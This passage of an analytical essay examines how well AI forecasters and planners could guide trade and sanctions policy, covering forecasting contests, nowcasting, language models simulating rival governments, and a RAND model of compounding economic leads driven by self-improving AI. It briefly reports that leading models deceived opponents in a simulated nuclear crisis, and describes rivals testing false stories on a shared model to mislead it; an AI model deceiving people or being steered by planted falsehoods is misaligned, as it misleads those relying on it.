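| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that professional forecasters' latest lead over the bots was too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1. A state with enough computing power to run hundreds of forecasters therefore gains little unless those forecasters are good.

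The other main test is ForecastBench, which compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. It uses the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters 0.017 points ahead, a gap equal to about a year of AI progress. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems, led by one from Cassi AI, had probably caught up.

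ForecastBench takes some questions from databases, such as those of economic statistics, and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events. AI caught up on the database questions first, in May. Database questions suit a machine that can look up a lot of past data, while market questions more often concern events without a close precedent.

The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute estimates how they would do on today's questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

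Another objection is that participants receive the current market price with each market question. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters would have scored better by copying that price. No forecaster, including the superforecasters, reliably beat it. A trade ministry trying to predict whether a rival will restrict magnets may have no such price to start from.

The Metaculus contests are better evidence, because the bots could not copy the professionals. On 5 September 2026, an AI system also won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The forecaster de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a year earlier he did not think AI was close to human performance, but now he does.

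These contests don't test forecasts over several years. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* points out, and good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check their longer predictions. A government deciding whether to pay for a rare-earth mine has to look much further ahead.

### Forecasting the economy

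Governments publish figures such as inflation and economic growth weeks or months after the period they describe. Economists therefore estimate these figures before they are published, which is called nowcasting. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models with web search, which estimated 16 American indicators every hour for six months, including growth, inflation, unemployment and house sales. The study compared the models' estimates with the median estimate of economists surveyed by Bloomberg, a financial information company, and with estimates from regional branches of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve.

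Zhao and colleagues weighted each indicator by its effect on share prices. They used past data to estimate how far the stock market moves when, say, inflation is higher than economists expected. For each new figure, they then calculated how the market would have moved if the model's estimate had been right, and compared this with how it actually moved. A score of 1 means the model's estimates predicted the market's moves perfectly, and 0 means they did as well as the Bloomberg estimate.

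The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, tied with the Bloomberg economists. Three tests found no sign that it had copied their estimate, which would also have produced a tie. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so today's models may do better. But results varied widely between indicators, and estimating last month's inflation is easier than predicting next year's.

The researchers ran the test live because language models' training data covers past events, which can make tests on old data misleading. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT forecast past inflation about as well as existing methods when told to act as if the result were unknown, but its real forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) changes the date in the request to check whether a model's answer draws on later information, and none of the language models it examined passed. A ministry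 that tested an AI planner on the rare-earth dispute of 2025 would have the same problem, because the planner's training data may include how the dispute ended.

Programs that learn only from economic statistics can also be slow to account for changes in policy. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) compares a neural network's forecasts of American inflation with those of professional forecasters in 12 quarterly surveys from 2021 to 2023. The network was much closer while inflation was rising, but the professionals were better at anticipating its fall. By then the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates sharply, and the professionals could use their knowledge of the economy to take that into account before it showed up in the network's data. *LGB+* (2026), which compares several kinds of machine learning with professional forecasters, also concludes that human judgment has an edge when policy changes the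 way the economy behaves.

### Can AI play a rival government?

Forecasting contests test predictions of events. A planner that searches through moves and replies also needs a simulated rival, and language models are an obvious candidate for that role.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with groups of American MBA students in four simulated crises. One concerned the American trade war with China and tensions over Taiwan, and the others were about the Arctic, the Middle East and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action from lists of three to six. All but the wildfire exercise had a second round. The researchers gave the models the same reading material and lists.

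In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude matched them most often. In the second round, the models matched the students only 16% to 33% of the time. Random picks from lists of this length would match 17% to 33% of the time, so the models' second-round choices were little or no use for predicting what the students would do.

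The experiment's design may explain part of this decline. The students discussed the results of the first round before they chose again. The researchers, however, instructed each model to give its choices for both rounds in a single answer, apparently for every country at once. The models would have had to plan the second round without knowing how the first had gone. A planner that told its simulated rival what had just happened might do better.

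The models mostly justified their choices by the need for stability and cooperation. Solopova and colleagues found little adversarial reasoning, and worry that such models cannot represent leaders who think in terms of power. Their evidence is mixed. They had another language model sort the explanations, and the largest category, "strategic stability", covered deterrence and the balance of power as well as avoiding conflict. The models also chose more severe actions in the second round, as the students did. The researchers also cite Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crisis, in which leading models deceived their opponents. A simulated government's ruthlessness may therefore depend on the situation and the instructions.

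These comparisons are with students, who may be a poor guide to what a government would do. *TRADEVERSE* (Banerjee and Dasgupta, 2026) uses real governments instead. It draws on 1,170 disputes from 1995 to 2026 in the records of the World Trade Organization (WTO), where countries complain about one another's trade rules. Governments discussed each dispute at about six meetings on average. In one dispute, China complained about Turkey's extra tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Turkey at first just thanked China for its interest, and six months later defended the tariffs as protection for a young industry.

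Banerjee and Dasgupta gave six language models three tasks. One was to name the types of product in dispute. The models found between 64% and 75% of the right categories, but also listed many wrong ones. Another was to identify the country defending its rules after the researchers had removed every country's name. The models succeeded between 81% and 93% of the time, almost as often as when only the defending country's name was missing, so they must have inferred the country from the content.

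All six models were better at identifying Western countries, a group in which the researchers include Japan. The gap ranged from about 7 to 17 percentage points, and the Chinese models had it too. DeepSeek, for example, identified Western countries 97% of the time and other countries 88% of the time. Banerjee and Dasgupta suspect that the models were trained on more text about the West. If the same gap affects predictions, a Chinese planner might model Western governments better than a Western planner could model China's, even if both used the same AI.

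In the last task, the models wrote the country's final statement in the dispute after reading everything that came before. Their statements were fluent and diplomatic but shared little specific content with the real ones. They scored between 3 and 11 on a 100-point measure of shared wording. That measure is harsh, since a diplomat can take the same position in different words. Five of the six models did better with the earlier history of the dispute, which suggests they followed how the positions developed.

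Even a perfect score on these tasks would not show that a model could predict policy. Recognising Turkey from its arguments is easier than predicting whether it will withdraw its tariffs, and what a government says at the WTO may differ from what it offers in private. The records are also public, so the models may have been trained on some of them.

### When a policy changes behaviour

The Lucas critique, the problem the AI Economist was meant to solve, applies to any planner that learns from past data. The economist Robert Lucas made the argument in 1976 about the models governments then used to set policy. Past data showed lower unemployment when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could create jobs by letting prices rise. But once workers expected higher inflation, they asked for higher wages, and the extra jobs disappeared.

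Export controls could mislead a planner in the same way. In a hypothetical case, a country has restricted magnet exports three times, each time for only a month, and foreign carmakers used up their stocks and waited. A planner that learns from this record would conclude that customers don't look for other suppliers, and might recommend using the controls every year. The carmakers would soon expect the controls and pay for a magnet plant somewhere else.

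To account for how people change their behavior under a new policy, designers usually model what people want instead of how they behaved in the past, and let the simulated people adapt, as the workers in the AI Economist did. Designers can also use a language model to infer from a new policy's text who will respond to it, which they can't do with a purely statistical program. But they can still get people's goals wrong or misjudge how quickly people adapt, and they have few past trade wars to check their assumptions against.

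Forecasters face a related problem when they predict the effects of a decision. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if an event occurs, from causal forecasts, which estimate what that event will cause. The two can differ a lot, and a planner needs the causal kind.

Suppose that relations between the United States and China are bad half of the time. When they are bad, the chance of an American tariff is 80% and the chance of a Chinese export control is 60%, whether or not there is a tariff. When relations are good, the chances are 20% and 10%. China will then impose controls in 50% of the cases with a tariff and in 20% of the cases without one. A forecaster who reported these figures would be accurate, but a planner would be wrong to conclude from them that tariffs provoke controls, because tariffs have no effect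 on controls in this example.

AI could break such a question into many smaller ones, for example by asking separately about cases where relations are good and where they are bad. Ten such variables give 1,024 combinations, which would be tedious for a person to work through but easy for an AI system. The method works only if the forecaster thinks of the variables that matter. According to Astral Codex Ten, nobody has published a study of how well it works, and when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers at the institute are now using a strategy game, Freeciv, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

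FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, describes a narrower solution in *Introducing Decision Forecasts*. It applies when one person makes the decision, the forecaster knows everything that person knows, the decision is close, and it is hard to undo. The forecaster then learns nothing new about the background from the decision, so whatever the forecaster expects to follow from it should be its effect. Tariffs fit these conditions poorly because several ministries and a legislature may have a say, and the government can withdraw a tariff the next week.

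### Hayek's objection

In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not plan rationally, and economists have argued ever since about whether central planners can know enough to plan an economy. Mises argued that without a market for machines and materials, the state would have no prices to use in working out whether it was cheaper to build something with steel or aluminium. In the 1930s Oskar Lange replied that planners could set prices themselves, raising them for goods that ran short and lowering them for goods that piled up.

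Friedrich Hayek's main contribution to this debate, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people. An engineer knows which motor will tolerate a weaker magnet, and a buyer knows which supplier tends to deliver late. Statistics average such details away, and people often cannot put what they know into words. Prices let them coordinate anyway. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people all over the world use less of it without needing to know why.

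Lange returned to the question in the 1960s and wrote that a computer could solve the equations for the whole economy in less than a second. This reply has become more popular since. Computing is now much cheaper, and companies record nearly every sale and shipment. Language models can read the contracts, emails and engineering reports that Soviet planners could never have processed. Large companies already plan internally on a scale that only states once did. The nowcasting results partly support Lange's reply. GPT-5, using a web search, tied with the economists in Bloomberg's survey, who can draw on whatever private information their banks and funds have.

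The Hayekian answer is that the main problem was always missing information, not calculating speed. Inflation is an average, the kind of knowledge that Hayek thought a central office could collect. But a planner choosing an export control needs to know how well particular foreign factories would cope without the product. Often the factories themselves don't know until the supply stops, so prices before an embargo don't contain this information either, and more computing power can't extract it from them. European prices for some rare earths jumped only after China had imposed its controls.

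Hayek's argument is nevertheless weaker against an AI planner for tariffs and sanctions than against a system like OGAS, because the planner leaves the market in place and can use its prices. It only has to predict whether enough factories will be in trouble, not how each one will cope.

The problem is also worse abroad than at home. A government can order its own companies to report their stocks and suppliers, or pay them to test substitutes, but it has no such power over foreign companies. States should therefore find their own weaknesses more easily than their rivals', which helps the defender.

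### Forecasts that change the result

People may read a forecast and act on it. Suppose that a government publishes a forecast of next year's magnet price, which would be 120 if buyers expected a price of 100. Each extra point in the forecast makes them stockpile more and raises the price by half a point:

price = 120 + 0.5 × (forecast − 100)

If the government publishes a forecast of 120, the price rises to 130 and the forecast is too low. If it publishes 140, the price rises to 140 and the forecast is right, but publishing it has made magnets more expensive. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that a forecaster who knows how people will respond can often find a forecast that remains correct after publication.

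A public forecast can fail when a rival gains by proving it wrong. If a minister announces that a rival will give in by March, the rival's leaders may hold out until April to avoid looking weak. If they would react this way to any date, the minister cannot announce a correct one. Forecasters can instead predict a range of outcomes or keep the forecast secret. Secrecy only partly solves the problem, because the government still has to act on the forecast, and a rival that sees it buying up magnets, for example, can guess what it expects.

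### Secret decisions and deception

Some decisions depend on a few people who hide their intentions or change their minds. If a leader is equally likely to impose an embargo or not and will decide on the day, the best possible forecast is 50%. Its Brier score will be 0.25 whatever happens, and more computing cannot improve it. Chaos in the atmosphere sets a similar limit on weather forecasts, which become no better than chance about 15 days ahead.

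Nobody knows how far ahead political events can be predicted. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, described by Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as accurately as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Events that had looked unpredictable to most people could be predicted, though with difficulty. Leaders who seem impulsive may also have habits that a program could learn from thousands of speeches and past decisions. An AI planner that reads more than any analyst might well predict further ahead, though it would have only one career per leader to learn from.

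Deception is harder to deal with because a rival can adapt it to the forecaster. AI systems forecast largely by reading, so a rival could publish false figures, leak a misleading memo or have officials give interviews that suggest it is about to compromise. The forecaster can check these against other sources, and AI makes it easier to compare many of them. If a country understates its magnet exports, for example, its customers' customs records or satellite photographs of its ports may expose it.

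A rival that can use the same AI model can also prepare deceptions more easily, by testing false stories on the model and releasing one that the model treats as true. This is harder to do with human analysts, because the rival has no copies of them to test stories on.

### Being more accurate than a rival

A planner that is often wrong can still be useful. When two countries compete for the same thing, such as the output of a mine or an alliance with a third country, each needs only to judge the thing's value better than its rival does. A country that is right 60% of the time should win more of these contests on good terms than one that is right 55% of the time.

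Ordinary forecasts are unlikely to give a state even that much of a lead, because good ones are now cheap enough for most trade ministries to produce. Superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week to answer a question, whereas FutureSearch takes about ten minutes and charges a few dollars. Jeffrey Liang, whose bot won the Metaculus Cup, says he built it in less than 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars of computing and data. The bot beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

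A state is more likely to gain from information that its rivals lack. Some AI forecasting companies already pay for data that isn't easily available to general models, and a government has customs records, confidential reports from its companies, and spies. An AI forecaster can improve predictions even when a more accurate source is available. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did worse than prediction markets on hard questions, but combining its forecasts with the market's was more accurate than using the market's alone.

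The most valuable predictions would be about how a rival will respond and how quickly its companies will find substitutes. Few outsiders can make these predictions well, and they are also where AI's record is weakest.

Both countries can lose a trade war, so predicting better than the rival does not guarantee a gain. Suppose a government can threaten an embargo. It gains 10 points if the rival gives in and loses 30 if the rival retaliates, so the threat is worth making only if its chance of success is above 75%. The true chance is 60%. The rival's planner estimates 20%, and the government's own planner estimates 90%, which is closer to the truth. At 90%, the threat appears to gain 6 points on average, so the government makes it, but at the true chance it loses 6 on average. If the government had admitted that it could not tell how the rival would react, it would have made no threat and lost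 nothing.

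## A model of when an economic lead compounds

Good planning might win a state a better trade deal or first claim on a mine's output, but the resulting lead compounds only if it brings further gains faster than rivals can catch up. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models mathematically when that would happen.

A decisive economic advantage (DEA) is a self-reinforcing economic lead that widens until the follower can no longer restore the balance. It differs from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage because a country could be far richer than its rival without being able or willing to dominate the world. Tom Davidson had already argued that faster growth alone could make one state dominant. The model sets out the conditions needed for a lead to keep growing.

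The economies in the model run on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all or nearly all of the economically valuable tasks humans can do. The results therefore apply to a possible future economy, not to the present contest between the United States and China.

### The four gaps

The model has two sides, a leader and a follower, and tracks how far apart they are in four respects. Technology (x) is how much a unit of work produces, whether a person or an AI system does it. Deployment (z) is how much AI labour the economy uses. Hardware (h) is the chips, data centres and electricity available to run AI, and capital (k) is everything else that helps produce goods, such as factories and machinery. Together, these four gaps determine the gap in income per person (y).

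Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the two sides are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, 1.39 means four times as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so inequality can become extreme quickly in this model.

Three equations give the yearly change in the first three gaps:

change in x = φ + λx·x + β·(z or h, whichever is smaller)

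change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h), where the last term applies only if z is larger than h

change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

| Symbol | Meaning | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware, which fades after 3 to 24 months | 0 to 1 a year |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if the follower catches up, positive if better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh this | −0.30 to 0.50 |
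| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI teaches a country to improve it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income speeds up the growth of hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

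A catch-up rate of −0.14 closes half of a gap in five years. Suppose that the head start is over, hardware is plentiful, the technology gap is 0.2 and the deployment gap is 0.1. Let β and ρ both be 0.9, and λx and λz both −0.2. The technology gap gains 0.9 × 0.1 from learning and loses 0.2 × 0.2 to catch-up, so it grows by 0.05 a year. The deployment gap gains 0.9 × 0.2 and loses 0.2 × 0.1, so it grows by 0.16. Because both gaps are now larger, each will add more to the other next year.

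Capital makes up 30% of the income gap, and technology and deployment the rest:

y = 0.3·k + 0.7·(x + z)

If capital adjusts quickly, investors build more factories wherever work is more productive, until the capital gap and the income gap both equal x + z. If capital adjusts slowly, the capital gap moves only 7% to 12% of the way towards the income gap each year. When hardware limits deployment, h replaces z in these formulas, because a country gets no output from AI it lacks the chips to run.

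Sytsma based the range for λz on how quickly smartphones spread, and the range for λh on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. There is no comparable evidence for β and ρ, which turn out to matter a great deal, so their ranges run from no effect to a very strong one.

### When deployment and learning feed each other

Suppose hardware is plentiful, the head start is over, and AI doesn't improve itself, so λx is negative. A deployment gap of 1 adds β to the technology gap each year, while catch-up removes a share of the technology gap. The two effects balance when the technology gap reaches β divided by the catch-up rate, |λx|. Similarly, a technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ divided by the catch-up rate for deployment.

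If we multiply the two, we get the deployment gap that a deployment gap of 1 can sustain after one trip round the loop. If the answer is above 1, both gaps keep growing. This is the same as saying that the lead compounds when

βρ > λx·λz

The numbers used above come from an example that Sytsma calls the flywheel. In that example, the left side is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. On their own, the gaps would halve every three and a half years, but learning and deployment far outweigh this effect. In the "scaling wall" example, AI progress stalls and the follower catches up faster. The left side is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, the right side is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, and the lead disappears.

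The condition doesn't include the head start. If the head start is longer, the gap is larger by the time it ends, but a longer head start can't turn a closing gap into a growing one. The condition also doesn't require AI to be better than people at their jobs. In the flywheel example, AI is only about as productive as they are.

### When hardware is the limit

A country that keeps expanding its use of AI will usually run short of chips or electricity. Wanting to deploy more AI then makes no difference, and the country's lead has to grow through a feedback loop instead. Income pays for hardware, which lets the country run more AI. By running more AI, the country learns how to improve its technology, which raises its income.

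With quickly adjusting capital, the income gap is x + h, so the equations become:

change in x = λx·x + β·h

change in h = μ·x + (λh + μ)·h

Hardware raises income, which pays for more hardware, so the hardware gap closes at the rate λh + μ, which is slower than λh alone. Following the loop round as before gives the second condition:

βμ > λx·(λh + μ)

The table applies both conditions to three of the report's examples.

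| Example | βρ | λx·λz | βμ | λx·(λh + μ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | 0.0005 | 0.06 | Gap closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | 0.01 | 0.015 | Gap closes very slowly |
| Flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 | Gap grows |

The stable gap shows why the second condition is needed. It easily meets the first condition, so with unlimited hardware the lead would compound. But the leader puts too little of its extra income into hardware to sustain its lead. "Stable" is slightly misleading, because the equations imply that the gap halves about every 32 years. Over the 20 years the model covers, the lead neither grows nor disappears.

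A hardware shortage slows the compounding of an economic lead but doesn't stop it. The gap doubles about every four and a half years, instead of about once a year without the shortage. A leader that started twice as rich would be four times as rich after four and a half years and 16 times as rich after nine. The shortage can even protect the leader, because the poorer side can't afford to build as much.

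Slow capital does not change the first condition and only delays income growth. When hardware is the limit, the second condition still applies, along with some more complicated ones.

### Four thousand simulated contests

In a fourth example, the "intelligence explosion", λx is positive. The leader's AI speeds up its own improvement by more than the follower can copy, so the technology gap grows even if learning from deployment contributes nothing.

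Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each and picked nearly all the parameters at random from their ranges, with every value in a range equally likely. The runs fall into eight groups of 500, by how long the head start lasts and how quickly capital adjusts. These are the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Capital | Gap closes | Gap grows, but stays below a hundredfold | Hundredfold income gap within 20 years |
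|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

Across all eight groups, the gap closes in 20% to 24% of runs and reaches a hundredfold in 39% to 62%. A leader that started equal to the follower would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to open a hundredfold gap in 20 years. If it then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, one year of that spending would equal ten years of the follower's output.

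In the middle group of runs, the leader is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. These runs count as DEAs because the gap is growing, but people living through one would struggle to distinguish it from ordinary differences in growth.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) included self-improving AI, and these took about ten years on average to reach it. Income and hardware drove 80 of the other 82 runs. The feedback loop between deployment and learning drove only two, because a country whose deployment grows fast enough to produce such a gap nearly always runs short of hardware. The runs without self-improving AI took longer, which would give a rival more time to react.

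### How much depends on self-improving AI

The simulations drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62% of runs, and a positive value guarantees that the gap grows. Most of the divergence follows from this choice of range, so the shares in the table are not probabilities.

The effect of the choice is easy to estimate. About 2,500 of the runs should have had self-improving AI, and about 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 without it, only about 5% did. Reweighting the same runs to give self-improving AI a 20% chance would therefore lower the overall share that reached a hundredfold gap from 51% to about 20%. That figure would still depend on the ranges chosen for the model's other inputs.

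The upper limit of 0.50 is based on recent growth in the efficiency of AI software, which has doubled about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year. Suppose automating AI research quadrupled this rate, adding 3 × 1.4. If half of the improvement mattered for technology in general, and the leader kept a quarter of the benefit after others copied what they could, the result would be 0.5 × 0.25 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53.

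This is an odd way to set λx. The calculation measures how much faster the leader improves than the follower, which would add about 0.5 to the gap every year, whatever its size. The model instead sets the yearly increase to 0.5 times the gap, so the gap grows faster as it gets larger. The two agree only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. They measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. They calculated that acceleration would be self-sustaining only if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic had reported being four times as productive with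 a model 16 points better than an early 2025 one, which is about 9% per point, compounded. By this rough estimate, the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, although the feedback seemed to be getting stronger.

Newer evidence points the same way. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that employees using the best internal model reported being 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. If productivity really doubled, that would meet the 15% threshold as long as the models gained no more than about five points over those months. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and AI research depends on more than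 their work.

Faster AI research would not by itself make λx positive. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from broad ones that raise economic output, and think the narrow ones may accelerate first. In the RAND model, by contrast, any gain in technology makes the whole economy more productive. Rivals may also copy advances quickly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that the United States has about ten times China's AI computing capacity but no durable lead in AI capabilities.

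### Can the follower stop it?

Sytsma took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap, went back to the moment when the leader first became five times as rich, and tested two responses. The first, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips and supplies. In its medium version, it weakens learning and reinvestment by 20% each, increases the effect of hardware shortages by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. The second, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. It weakens learning by 10% and the effect of technology on deployment by 20%, and lowers λz by 0.02. In the strong versions, the changes are 50% larger.

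| Response | Self-improving AI: hundredfold gap avoided | Average delay if not | No self-improving AI: hundredfold gap avoided | Average delay if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 67.5% | 4.9 years |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 0.0 years | 14.5% | 0.8 years |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 0.1 years | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

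Denial works well against a lead built on hardware and income. In the flywheel example, medium denial reduces βμ from 0.09 to 0.058 and raises the other side of the condition from 0.02 to 0.034. The gap still grows, but it takes nearly 13 years to double instead of four and a half. Strong denial brings the two sides almost level, at 0.044 and 0.042, and the gap would take more than a century to double.

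In runs with self-improving AI, λx can be as high as 0.50, and even strong denial lowers it by only 0.06. Starting strong denial while the gap is still small helps somewhat, preventing a hundredfold gap in about a quarter of these runs.

Containment does badly partly because two of its three changes are to ρ and λz, which don't appear in the condition that applies when hardware is the limit. Hardware was the limit in nearly all of the runs without self-improving AI. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether a real ban on a rival's AI would work, since a ban that also cut the rival's export earnings could reduce its spending on hardware. The results without self-improving AI are also based on only about 80 runs.

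The follower in these simulations has a fifth of the leader's income, yet it restricts the leader's supplies at no cost to itself. A real follower could do this only if it or its allies controlled a chokepoint, as China does with rare earths. The leader could also retaliate, and it would have more money to do so.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so a country can always produce more by running more AI. Sytsma relaxes this in an appendix and finds that a DEA could still happen, though perhaps at a different speed. But the appendix covers only cases in which enough AI could still make up for a lack of people. If some essential work had to be done by people, a lead in deployment would be worth much less. One standard formula for this, in which human labour counts as 1, is:

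effective labour = 1 ÷ (1 + 1/AI labour)

The result is 0.5 when AI labour equals human labour and rises only to 1 with unlimited AI. Even an infinite lead in deployment would therefore make the leader at most twice as productive as a follower whose AI labour equals its human labour.

The equations are also linear, so each effect stays equally strong however large the gap becomes. This leads to absurd results at the extremes. If the leader's technology starts out 10% better and λx is 0.50, then after 20 years it would be better by a factor with more than 900 digits, even without help from deployment. In practice, a larger gap gives the follower more to copy and a stronger reason to copy it. Sytsma acknowledges that if catch-up sped up as the gap grew, fewer leads would compound and the rest would level off, though possibly at a very high level.

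The model leaves out politics too. The two sides do not trade, form alliances, negotiate or go to war, and neither faces opposition from its own citizens. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026) reports that economists expect the Democrats' wins in the 2026 midterm elections to make building data centres in the United States slower and more expensive. In the model's terms, voters would be reducing μ in the leading country. The model also assumes that AGI does what its operators want, so a leader never has to slow down because its systems are unsafe.

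Some of these omissions favour the leader and others favour the follower. A follower might find allies, but a leader might attract the follower's best engineers or buy its companies. The two conditions are still a useful list of what to measure, even though the simulated percentages are not forecasts.

### Where planning would enter

The model has no variable for planning, so two states with the same technology, deployment, hardware and capital have the same future in it, even if only one has an excellent AI planner. Planning can affect the outcome only through the model's other parameters. What follows is an inference from the equations, not a result that RAND reported.

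A planner might give a state a larger head start, for example by securing chips before a rival does. This would affect how large the lead becomes, but not whether it compounds. If the gap already doubles every four and a half years, a planner that doubled it at the start would make it reach every later size four and a half years sooner. If the gap is closing, doubling it would only delay the follower in catching up.

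A planner might also help a government spread AI through the economy faster, which would raise ρ. In the scaling-wall example, the lead would compound only if ρ rose from 0.1 to more than 1.25, which is above the range RAND tested. And ρ no longer matters once hardware is the limit.

Reinvestment looks more promising. A planner could find the power line or chip-making tool that is delaying the most data centres and direct money there, so that the same income buys more hardware. Geoeconomic measures such as well-chosen export controls could slow the follower's catch-up. The table shows how large each change alone would have to be to make a lead compound when hardware is the limit.

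| Change | Stable gap | Scaling wall |
|---|---|---|
| More hardware from the same income (μ) | 29% more | 21 times as much |
| More learning from deployment (β) | 50% more | 120 times as much |
| Slower catch-up in technology (λx) | 33% slower | 99% slower |
| Slower catch-up in hardware (λh) | 22% slower | 95% slower |

Planning could therefore change whether a lead compounds if the two sides of the condition were already close, as in the stable gap. In a case like the scaling wall, no plausible improvement in planning would be enough. Nobody has measured these parameters well enough to know which case a real contest would resemble.

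Even a change of 29% is not obviously large. Sytsma chose the range of μ to represent annual spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3% to 10% of GDP. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* (2026) put American investment in data centres, computers and all software at about 3.5% of GDP early in the year. CBS News reported that spending by the largest technology companies was set to double in 2026 to around $800 billion. Spending is only a rough guide to μ, which measures how strongly extra income speeds up the growth of hardware. Still, companies seeking profit have changed investment by much more than a planner would need to, and a government planner would have to add to what those companies were already doing.

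Crossing the threshold would also make little difference at first. In the stable-gap example, the leader starts out twice as rich as the follower, half because of better technology and half because of more hardware. After 20 years, it would be about 1.6 times as rich. If better planning raised μ by half, well past the threshold, it would instead be about 2.7 times as rich. That would be a substantial gain in power, but far short of a hundredfold gap, and the follower would have had two decades to respond.

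A planner might instead produce many small gains without changing any of these rates. Suppose it adds 1% to the leader's technology gap every year indefinitely. In the scaling wall case, catch-up soon cancels each gain, and the leader ends up only about 4% richer. In the stable gap case, the same yearly gain makes the leader about 35% richer, but only after many decades.

Planning would compound only if greater wealth made a state a better planner and its better plans then made it richer. The model does not include this loop, and extra wealth might improve planning only a little. A leader that was twice as rich could afford twice as much computing power for its planner, but with ten options at every move, looking one move further ahead can take ten times as much.

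## Whether one state could outgrow the rest, or rivals would catch up

The RAND model has two sides that do not trade with each other. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow all the others combined without attacking anyone. He tentatively concludes that it could, but only if it tried hard to stop other countries from copying its technology.

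### When larger economies grow faster

If two economies both grow by 5% a year and one starts twice as large, it will still be twice as large in a hundred years. Davidson expects AGI to change this, because a country could spend its output on chips and robots whose work would produce more output to spend. Its growth rate would then rise as it got richer. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

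One equation for growth of this kind is

dY/dt = 0.05Y²

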